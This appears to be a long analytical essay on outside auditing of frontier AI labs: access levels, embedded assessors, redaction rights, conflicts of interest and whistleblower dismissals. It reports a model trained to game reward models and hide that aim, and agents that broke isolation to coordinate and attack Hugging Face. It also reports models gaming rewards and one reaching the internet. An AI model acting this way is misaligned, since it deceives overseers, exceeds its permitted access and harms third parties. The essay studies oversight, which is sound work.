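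Casper and colleagues argue that an audit with only black-box access misses too much. An assessor with white-box access can mount stronger attacks, which makes the test harder to pass. She can study the activations instead of relying on the model's account of its own behaviour, which may be wrong. She can also fine-tune the model (train it a little further) to find out whether it still has an ability that its refusals conceal. A thief who copied the weights could do the same. Documents help her decide what to test. If they show that engineers trained a biology filter almost entirely on English examples, she can start by testing it in other languages.

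The group that became METR faced these limits when testing GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an early statement that reliably judging the model's riskier abilities would require the testers to examine the final version and fine-tune it themselves.

Casper and colleagues propose limiting the added risk of leaks with technical, physical and legal protections, such as an interface that doesn't let the assessor copy the weights.

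Still, outsiders have found many failures without such access. The four people who got through Anthropic's public challenge in 2025 could see only the model's answers and their scores. One working jailbreak proves that a guardrail can fail, however little the attacker knew about it. Deeper access matters more when an assessor finds no failures and has to judge how much weight that result deserves, or when engineers want to know why a guardrail failed. The paper's argument also rests on what each method can do, and it doesn't compare finished audits at different levels of access.

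### A model with a planted secret

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a comparison in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which reports an experiment at Anthropic. They trained a model to pursue an aim its users wouldn't want and not to reveal it, then asked people who didn't know the aim to find it.

The aim concerned reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. A language model can learn to exploit flaws in these programs instead of giving better answers. The researchers trained their model on invented documents about such flaws, including a supposed preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit many of the flaws and to conceal doing so. The model also exploited flaws that appeared in the documents but not in this later training, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and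 not just individual exploits.

Four teams investigated the model. The three that had its weights and training data all found its aim. The fourth, which could use the model only much as a customer would, did not. The successful teams used behavioural attacks, searched the training data, and used a tool that breaks activations into features a person can interpret.

With only four teams, this result is weaker support for Casper and colleagues than it appears. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, the team with the least access had a one-in-four chance of being that team. If there had been three teams with more access and three with less, and only the three with less had failed, the probability of that split arising by chance would be one in 20. With four teams in each group, it would be one in 70. The team that failed may also have been less skilled or less lucky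 than the others.

A larger experiment of this design would still leave some questions open. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the result doesn't show which they needed. The researchers also planted the aim partly through documents, which left a written trail in the data. A flaw that arises by accident may leave no such trail, and access to the data would then help less.

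Customers and volunteers can't test some guardrails because they have no access to them. These include the monitors developers use to watch their own agents at work inside the company. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, and that summer one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. According to METR's *Updates*, the testers found new vulnerabilities both times.

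### Six days on the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. According to METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 agents instead exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's own technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

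Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

Reading 70,000 messages and files at one minute each would take one person nearly 1,200 hours, while three people working ten hours a day for six days have 180. The investigators therefore handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as "significantly worse" than that of human researchers. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He also said that the team lacked good methods for understanding what many AI agents are trying to do when they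 work together.

Given these limits, the figure of 700 agents is probably more reliable than the explanation of why they attacked. A simple program can count messages, and a second program can check the count. Explaining the attack means interpreting many ambiguous messages, and the investigators had to leave much of that to software they didn't fully trust.

METR had published its view of what such investigations need on 28 July, including the questions they should answer and the access they might require. In this case, more files would not have helped much without more people and time to read them.

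### What embedded assessors can see

The attack alarmed people well beyond the AI industry, and in September both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outsiders work inside the companies for longer. By mid-November both had signed agreements, but the terms were very different.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is setting up for assessors. Assessors in the first tier carry out narrow investigations, those in the second receive more information, and those in the third have access similar to an employee's. METR is the only assessor in the third tier so far, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. OpenAI agreed separate terms with each of its four assessors. A dash in the table marks a point that the announcements and news reports don't specify.

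| Assessor | Staff | Duration | What the assessor can see | Who chooses the interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** (third tier) | Six | — | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic encourages employees in general to share information |
| **SecureBio at Anthropic** (first tier) | — | One review at first | Material for a review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in the August risk report | — |
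| **Accenture at Anthropic** | — | Investment planned over five years | More limited access than METR, with details unsettled | — |
| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Six | Four months | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, monitoring systems and records of suspicious behaviour | OpenAI |
| **METR at OpenAI** | — | — | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access "agreed" but undefined | — |
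| **Transluce at OpenAI** | OpenAI approves each person | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety-case documents | OpenAI |
| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | — | — | Models during training, with "deep access" to internal systems | — |

METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the broadest and probably comes closest to AAL-2, the second of the four AI Assurance Levels. An assessor who can use internal systems freely may come across a problem that nobody thought to ask about. If employees are also allowed to approach the assessor, she doesn't have to guess who knows about it.

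Anyone who relied only on Anthropic's announcement of its partnership with Accenture would have overestimated Accenture's access. In September, Anthropic said that embedded assessors would have access "comparable to an employee's", but that the details were still being worked out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. A month later, CNA reported that all of Anthropic's partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Anthropic may well widen these, and it has said that it would consider doing so for SecureBio.

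Even METR's six people have a great deal to read. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place permanently in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison works against the company, because a large bank gets whole teams of examiners with decades of practice. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he predicts six people who also have to design their own tests will spend most of their effort keeping up with documents. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the arrangement "the best news I've seen all week". Krell would also rather have it than not, but his objection fits what happened in the Hugging Face investigation, where time ran short while there were still records to examine.

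### Altman's promise and OpenAI's terms

In September Altman said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The terms of 16 November fall short of that. Transluce, one of the assessors, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

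Critics object most strongly to the limits on assessors' conversations with employees. Apollo may speak freely only with employees on an OpenAI-approved list. If someone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem to have real permission to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal Slack messages. She values interviews because employees "tell you what you're missing".

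Suppose an engineer knows that her team switched off a monitor for a week to meet a deadline. If she isn't on the interview list, she has to tell her employer that she wants to talk, and she may well keep quiet, especially after OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October. An assessor could then test the monitor thoroughly and correctly report that it works, without learning that it had been switched off.

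Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the industry closely, is less dismissive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, he praises OpenAI's choice of assessors and the investigations they will carry out, and points out that nobody forced the company to do this. But he also says that the terms don't meet Altman's pledge, and he worries that OpenAI tied the programme to its commitments under the White House document without mentioning that stronger pledge.

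OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list and can ask the company for a formal statement about something they heard informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, says the assessors are getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also has an ordinary business reason for caution, because assessors work with its competitors. METR, for example, has agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

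This reply is a better defense of the pilots than of the pledge. How much access is enough depends on what an assessor wants to establish. Apollo plans to examine four claims. One is that reasoning behind an attempt to undermine OpenAI's controls would be detectable, and Apollo can test much of that with a good selection of models and monitors. Another is that no model has made such an attempt during internal use. A selection of records is much weaker evidence for that claim, because the one bad case may be in the records OpenAI left out. This could happen even if OpenAI hid nothing, since a company can overlook its own incidents, as Anthropic did with one of its own the first time it looked.

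METR's work at OpenAI raises the same problem. In October METR proposed that outsiders studying unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that METR's assessment there will be narrower than METR proposed. METR can still find serious flaws, but a report that finds none will be weaker evidence about the company as a whole.

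### What they can publish

Developers worry at least as much about what assessors publish as about what they see. CNA reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over publication to protect their trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. The terms now differ considerably.

| Assessor | What the developer may remove | Does the developer have to approve publication? | Can the assessor say that something is missing? |
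|---|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Narrow categories, including customer data, privileged material and architecture | No, for findings on risks, incidents and practices | Yes, and it can dispute the removal in public |
| **SecureBio at Anthropic** | — | Yes | — |
| **Accenture at Anthropic** | — | — | — |
| **Apollo Research at OpenAI** | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | For what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently | Yes, including when OpenAI declines to confirm what an employee said |
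| **METR at OpenAI** | — | — | — |
| **Transluce at OpenAI** | Intellectual property and other non-public information, at OpenAI's request | Transluce has editorial control, but can't publish results on internal-only models | Yes, if the restrictions affected its conclusions, and it will list refused requests for access |
| **Goodfire at OpenAI** | — | — | Plans to publish, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

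A broad enough right to redact a report can have the same effect as a veto over its publication. A developer that can remove any non-public information can remove all the reasons for an assessor's conclusion. Letting assessors say that something is missing limits this damage. Suppose developers remove an adverse finding from 20 of every 100 reports. Readers can't tell which 20 are misleading unless assessors are allowed to mention the removals.

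Developers also remove innocuous confidential details, so a notice that material was removed is not enough. Readers also need to know whether the conclusion depends on that material. METR, Apollo and Transluce have all secured some right to explain whether it does.

METR and Redwood had no such right when they tested OpenAI's monitors that summer. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages from them, while the public got a broad summary. Both organisations had agreed to this and said they expected more openness in future.

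OpenAI's terms with Transluce include one surprisingly strong provision that gives the Safety and Security Committee the complete, unredacted findings and lets Transluce raise disputes with the committee directly. The committee would then no longer depend only on briefings from the company's leadership. But the public can't see how the committee responds, and the terms ban publishing anything about internal-only models, which are the models outsiders know least about.

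Apollo's rule about conversations is harder to judge. It reasonably stops an assessor from publishing rumours as fact, but it also lets OpenAI refuse to confirm something true and embarrassing. Apollo can then report the refusal, though readers won't know whether OpenAI was suppressing a serious problem or declining to endorse a rumour.

An assessor can also negotiate with several developers at once. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a single public report that disclosed only the non-public information the companies had approved. METR designed the exercise to repeat at intervals, whether or not anyone is releasing a model, so a company can't avoid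 scrutiny by keeping a dangerous model internal.

### A verdict with most of the evidence removed

METR's study of how fast AI is speeding up research at Anthropic shows the effect a broad redaction right can have. The study bears on how strong Anthropic's guardrails have to be and how soon, though it did not test a guardrail. METR worked on it from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Anthropic shared internal data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models. About 15 key employees gave interviews, within an agreed scope that left out the most sensitive topics.

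METR published its main conclusions on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate of that share as about 80%, again with a lot of uncertainty.

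Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the roughly 100 pages METR submitted. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic left the highest-level conclusions alone but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which concerned a February report, five passages had been missing from Anthropic's public version.

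Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he argued that an account of exactly what drives the speedup would be commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk that worried METR.

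The argument is serious whether or not one trusts Anthropic's motives, because publishing a method that had doubled the pace of research could well lead competitors to copy it. However, the same argument would justify removing almost any strong evidence of acceleration, since the strongest evidence is likely to show what caused it. Anthropic also made the final decision about an assessment of itself, shortly before it planned to sell shares to the public.

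METR could still publish something important it had learned from its access. In August, Anthropic's public risk report had described a significant speedup from AI that fell short of doubling the pace of research. The private version put the central estimate just below two and said it was more likely too high than too low. It also said a figure above two seemed plausible, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

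The numerical difference is tiny, but readers of the public version would have thought Anthropic more certain than it was. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Making that comparison required the private report, and readers would not have heard of it if Anthropic had held a veto and used it.

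### What a reader can check

A reader can check only part of the November study. METR's most precise figure comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. The index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's own published figure was 1.7, and METR says its estimate is higher because it included newer models that weren't yet public. Outsiders can run similar tests only on models that Anthropic has released. According to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, those models alone would also support a different explanation, in which Claude Mythos was a single jump and progress otherwise continued at its old pace.

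The claim that AI caused most of the acceleration is harder to check. Anthropic's employees estimated in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated these polls as very weak evidence. METR also found no serious bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but said it wasn't confident in this conclusion because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion, so readers can't tell what changed METR's mind.

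Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of the evidence, and METR has to trust that Anthropic supplied the right evidence. In a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information from METR because it considered the information too sensitive. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so another expert with the same documents might have reached a different conclusion.

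METR's record gives readers some reason to trust it. In May, METR wrote that an Anthropic report didn't adequately support its own conclusion. In November, it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which at least shows readers where its argument has gaps. This record is evidence that METR is honest, but an honest assessor can still misread ambiguous data.

A second assessor could check for such mistakes without making the evidence public. Anthropic could give the full 100 pages to another group, bound by the same secrecy, and let it publish whether it agreed. Mowshowitz supports a more forceful version, in which Congress would subpoena the complete report. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data included three models that finished training between July and October. If Anthropic releases them,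 outsiders can also test whether they are as capable as METR's trend implies. Anthropic could also agree now on a date for publishing the redacted evidence, because a method that gives it a lead this year may be widely known in two years.

The November study began before Anthropic's embedded programme and ran under different terms. Under the newer agreement, Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, and METR can say publicly if it disagrees. It is unclear whether those categories would cover the methods that made Anthropic's research faster. If they do, METR could face the same problem in its next report on the subject.

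Guardrail tests should be easier to publish than the acceleration study, where the evidence itself was commercially valuable. The dangerous part of a guardrail test is usually the attack, and an assessor can leave it out while still reporting how long it took, what it achieved and whether the developer has fixed the flaw. The UK AI Security Institute published its six-hour figure for GPT-5.5, which told criminals nothing useful. A contract that let a developer remove such a figure would mainly protect the developer's reputation.

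## Whether it matters who pays and chooses the assessor

An assessor who can see and publish everything may still soften a report if a harsh one would lose her the next contract. No published experiment seems to have tested this with AI assessors. The best evidence comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed who chose and paid the auditors and measured the effects, which they report in *Truth-telling by third-party auditors and the response of polluting firms*.

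### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the state's High Court ordered heavily polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid a private firm, whose staff visited three times a year, measured pollution in the smoke and waste water, and reported to the plant and the state's pollution board. The board recertified audit teams every two years and could strike off a firm for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that should have cost about 40,000 at a typical textile plant. Many auditors presumably saved money by skipping some measurements.

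For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 plants to be audited under different rules. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, whom they paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat about a fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy, with the most accurate half of auditors receiving 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

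Near the end, the engineers also re-measured some of the plants that still hired their own auditors. Those auditors had reported 7% of airborne particle readings above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed a plant within the limit, compared with about 5% under the new rules.

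About six months after the last audits, the plants under the new rules also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the improvement was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The difference was partly due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and it fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about honest reporting than about pollution.

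Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they reported higher pollution at the plants the researchers assigned to them. This makes it unlikely that the new rules simply attracted more honest firms.

Duflo and colleagues can't say how much each change contributed, because they introduced the changes as a package and had too few plants to test each one separately. They think the changes depend on each other. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors known for leniency would win business despite occasional re-checks. If nobody re-checked, a plant could pay its assigned auditor to lie. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which is some separate evidence that the bonus worked, but something else may have changed at the same time.

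The researchers also doubled government inspections at some plants, from about two a year to four. Preliminary results in a companion report, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), suggest that this led to more citations but no significant fall in pollution. A law that only made AI developers undergo more tests might be similarly disappointing.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

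Gujarat's old audit system closely resembles the one the FRONTIER Act would create for the largest AI developers. In both, companies choose and pay private assessors, and the government can revoke an assessor's licence. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom and helped draft language for the bill, told CNBC (2026) that without government oversight, assessors who depend on developers for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff". But many of Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though they could lose their government licences. The threat of losing a licence is probably a weak deterrent unless officials regularly check the work behind the reports.

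Other industries have had similar trouble. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it didn't want to upset a valuable client. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling bonds could shop around for a good credit rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by those companies seemed to have more business at stake.

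These examples are only a rough guide to AI. In Gujarat, each pollutant had a numerical limit and a standard way to measure it, so a second team could show that the first had got it wrong. But two honest red teams can test the same filter and reach different conclusions because one thought of a better attack. Re-checks would therefore catch fewer lenient assessors, and some assessors might be punished for being unlucky.

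The dishonesty in Gujarat was also unusually crude. Nobody has shown that an AI assessor invented results, and assessors are more likely to leave out a doubtful finding or choose a milder word. Reforms might therefore improve AI assessments much less than they improved pollution reports, and the improvement would be harder to measure.

In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms worked for the plants, and they did much the same job. Advanced AI has few developers and few assessors, and the assessors have different specialities, so a regulator who assigned them by lottery might send a biologist to investigate whether a model hides its reasoning. Finally, Gujarat's pollution board had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment, so the dirtiest plants had good reason to fear an honest report. An AI developer may have much less reason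 to fear one.

### How AI assessors support themselves

METR, the best-known AI assessor, doesn't fit the Gujarat pattern because it accepts no payment for its risk assessments. It took none from OpenAI for investigating the Hugging Face attack, and relies on donations instead. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC. If donors gave because they think AI is dangerous, METR might worry about disappointing them with a reassuring report, though there is no evidence that this has affected its findings.

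Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI give METR access to their models and free use of them, which it needs for its own research and engineering as well as for assessments. A developer that disliked a report could hurt METR by withdrawing these benefits, so refusing payment doesn't remove the "soft pressure" that METR's Rif Saurous described.

Other assessors take money from investors or from the developers themselves. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests for AI models, announced a $40 million funding round in August and has grown from eight employees to about 30 this year. Its investors presumably want it to win customers. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded assessors, who come from Faculty, an AI business that Accenture owns. Anthropic said it was paying for them because the work was urgent, and that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or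 government sources". The company is right about the long term, but its present arrangement has the same basic weakness as the one in Gujarat.

ITPro reports that Goodfire's work at OpenAI includes debugging models during training, so it is closer to the Andersen problem. The debugging is useful engineering, but Goodfire would be assessing its own work if it later had to judge whether those models were safe.

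Individual assessors can also have a personal stake. Koivula and Tlaie point out that many qualified assessors used to work for AI companies and may hold shares they can't sell yet. If a former employee holds $2 million in a developer's shares and her report would lower their value by 5%, publishing it would cost her $100,000, whoever pays her salary. An assessor may also hope for a job at the company she is examining. California's new auditor law bars people from auditing work they were recently responsible for at a client, but that rule doesn't address jobs they hope to get.

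People change jobs often because the field is small. Paul Christiano, for example, has moved between OpenAI and the US government. Ryan Greenblatt was chief scientist at Redwood Research when METR hired him as a contractor for the Hugging Face investigation, and he later joined METR's staff.

In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking for standards for independent assessors. They wanted assessors to have full editorial control and to disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. According to Jefferson Public Radio, they also suggested that each company admit several groups and give each the same access as its own safety staff. With several groups inside, a developer would find it harder to get rid of a critic without anyone noticing.

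OpenAI's four assessors work under narrower terms, and Mother Jones objects that a truly independent investigation would not let the company dictate the terms. But OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* says that outside teams use their own methods in open-ended tests of the company's models. An assessor who chooses her own methods is harder for a developer to influence, but the developer can still pick an assessor whose methods it likes.

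### The dismissals at OpenAI

Assessors also rely on employees to tell them what the documents leave out, and the employees depend on the developer for their salaries. Some months before the Hugging Face attack, two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a letter in which twenty House Democrats described this exchange, citing the *New York Times*. An outside assessor would have learned a great deal from either employee.

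On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI.

The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account of the dismissals. In September a news site reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made its reasoning less visible. OpenAI began looking for a leak and suspected Greenblatt was the source. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, and found that some of them had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt on Signal. A week later OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. Greenblatt denies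 leaking anything to the news site.

OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that it did not dismiss them for raising concerns. In its 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says its investigation found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. It told NPR that each had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside assessor, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It also says Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it wasn't the only reason for the dismissals.

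The researchers call these reasons a pretext. Korbak says OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes a post in which he wrote, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." Balesni says he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, and that he had removed company secrets before sharing it. OpenAI told Wang it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

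Outsiders can't settle this. A company may have good legal reasons not to publish evidence against former employees, and an employee can sincerely believe she shared nothing secret when her employer disagrees. But OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak and he said he had shared only a harmless document. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who commented on the new dismissals believed the researchers, largely because of the company's record.

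The effect on other employees may be much the same whoever is right. If they don't know what Korbak did wrong, their safest course is to tell assessors as little as possible. In their letter, the three described fear among their former colleagues. This is second-hand evidence from one side of the dispute, but such fear is also what one would expect. The researchers also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but in November it signed a new agreement with METR.

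The law gives such employees limited help. As enacted in 2025, California's SB 53 forbids developers of the most advanced models from punishing safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to deal with it. It does not cover reports to an outside assessor. An engineer who told the attorney general that her team had switched off a monitor could therefore have legal protection that she would lack if she told METR. The House Democrats asked Sam Altman to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information, but such a promise would protect employees less than a right they could enforce in court.

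### Remedies and their costs

The proposed remedies deal with different failures, and some would do little on their own.

| Remedy | What it is meant to prevent | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Pooled levy:** developers pay into a common fund, which pays assessors | Softer reports in return for the next fee | Developers can still punish a critic by withdrawing access |
| **Assignment by a regulator or fund** | Shopping for a lenient assessor | The regulator may choose badly or favour a developer |
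| **Random re-checks by a second team** | Careless or dishonest work | More people see the developer's secrets, and honest teams may disagree |
| **Rotation after a fixed period** | Growing too close to one client | Each new team has to learn the system again |
| **Bans on equity, and waiting periods between jobs** | Personal gain from a favourable report | Fewer experts can do the work |
| **Published refusals** of access or of a particular assessor | Quietly excluding critics | Works only if customers or officials care |

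A pooled levy could raise enough money for audits. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which in 2025 would have come to about $10 million to $50 million per company. At the prices estimated in *Frontier AI Auditing*, even $10 million would pay for at least 16 audits at the lowest assurance level. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose the assessors. Independent selection is important because a developer that picked its own assessor could still reward leniency, even if a common fund paid.

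After a boiler explosion at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded a jointly funded association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Because the association would have to pay for the next explosion, its inspectors had a strong reason to find defects. Koivula and Tlaie would like insurers to play a similar role in AI, but they admit that this is harder when a single failure could cause damage around the world.

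Re-checking reports deters leniency only if the penalties are large. Suppose a lenient report would win an assessor a further contract worth $500,000, and a second team re-checks one report in five. If the second team always spots a lenient report, the penalty has to be more than $2.5 million to outweigh the expected gain (0.2 × $2.5 million = $500,000). If it spots only half of them, which may be optimistic for a guardrail test, the penalty has to be more than $5 million. A small nonprofit couldn't pay that. It is much easier to have someone other than the developer assign the next contract, so that leniency doesn't help the assessor win it.

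Rotation looks like the weakest remedy on its own. Gujarat already had a three-year limit, but its auditors still filed false reports because a plant that had to replace one lenient firm could hire another. Koivula and Tlaie recommend combining rotation with a fund that chooses the assessors, which would stop companies from picking another lenient firm. Rotation would still be difficult in AI, where a team might spend months learning a developer's systems and there may be no equally good team to replace it.

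A ban on holding shares in the company under assessment seems worth its drawbacks, at least for the people who write the report. Former employees who can't sell their shares could still explain to the assessment team how a system works. A long ban on assessors taking jobs at developers is harder to justify while experts are scarce, and a shorter waiting period would remove much of the temptation.

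Assessors could start publishing developers' refusals immediately, because this needs no fund or regulator. Apollo and Transluce already have some right to do this at OpenAI, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes it as an essential part of the pilot. But both have the right only because OpenAI gave them access. An assessor that is never invited has no refusal to report, so developers would also have to publish the names of assessors they turned away or did not invite back.

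None of these measures would make it safer for an employee to talk to an assessor. Koivula and Tlaie propose a protected channel through which assessors could report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. Lawmakers could extend this protection to employees. Korbak and his colleagues have asked for something simpler, a clear statement from OpenAI of how its staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could write one quickly, and engineers could check it before answering METR's questions.

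## Whether adverse findings change decisions without legal force

If an engineer tells METR that her team switched off a monitor, and METR publishes what it learns, the developer can ignore the finding unless a law compels it to act. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic chose to halt some of their work at least seven times after bad results that no law required them to act on. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe most of these halts.

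| Developer and date | What stopped | Who or what raised the alarm | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | A training run for Claude Mythos Preview, which went back to an earlier point | Insiders, who saw the model gaming its rewards | Three days of training discarded |
| Anthropic, April | All changes to the environments in which it trains models | Insiders, who found faulty environments | About a month |
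| OpenAI, July–August | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on models meant for release | An incident, the attack on Hugging Face | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Incidents during tests by outsiders | Several weeks for the training environments |
| OpenAI, August | Parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release | Insiders, who measured its hacking ability | Several weeks |
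| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | An incident, when a model in training reached the internet | 11 days |
| OpenAI, September | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Insiders, who tested its behaviour | No new date reported |

### The release that OpenAI shelved

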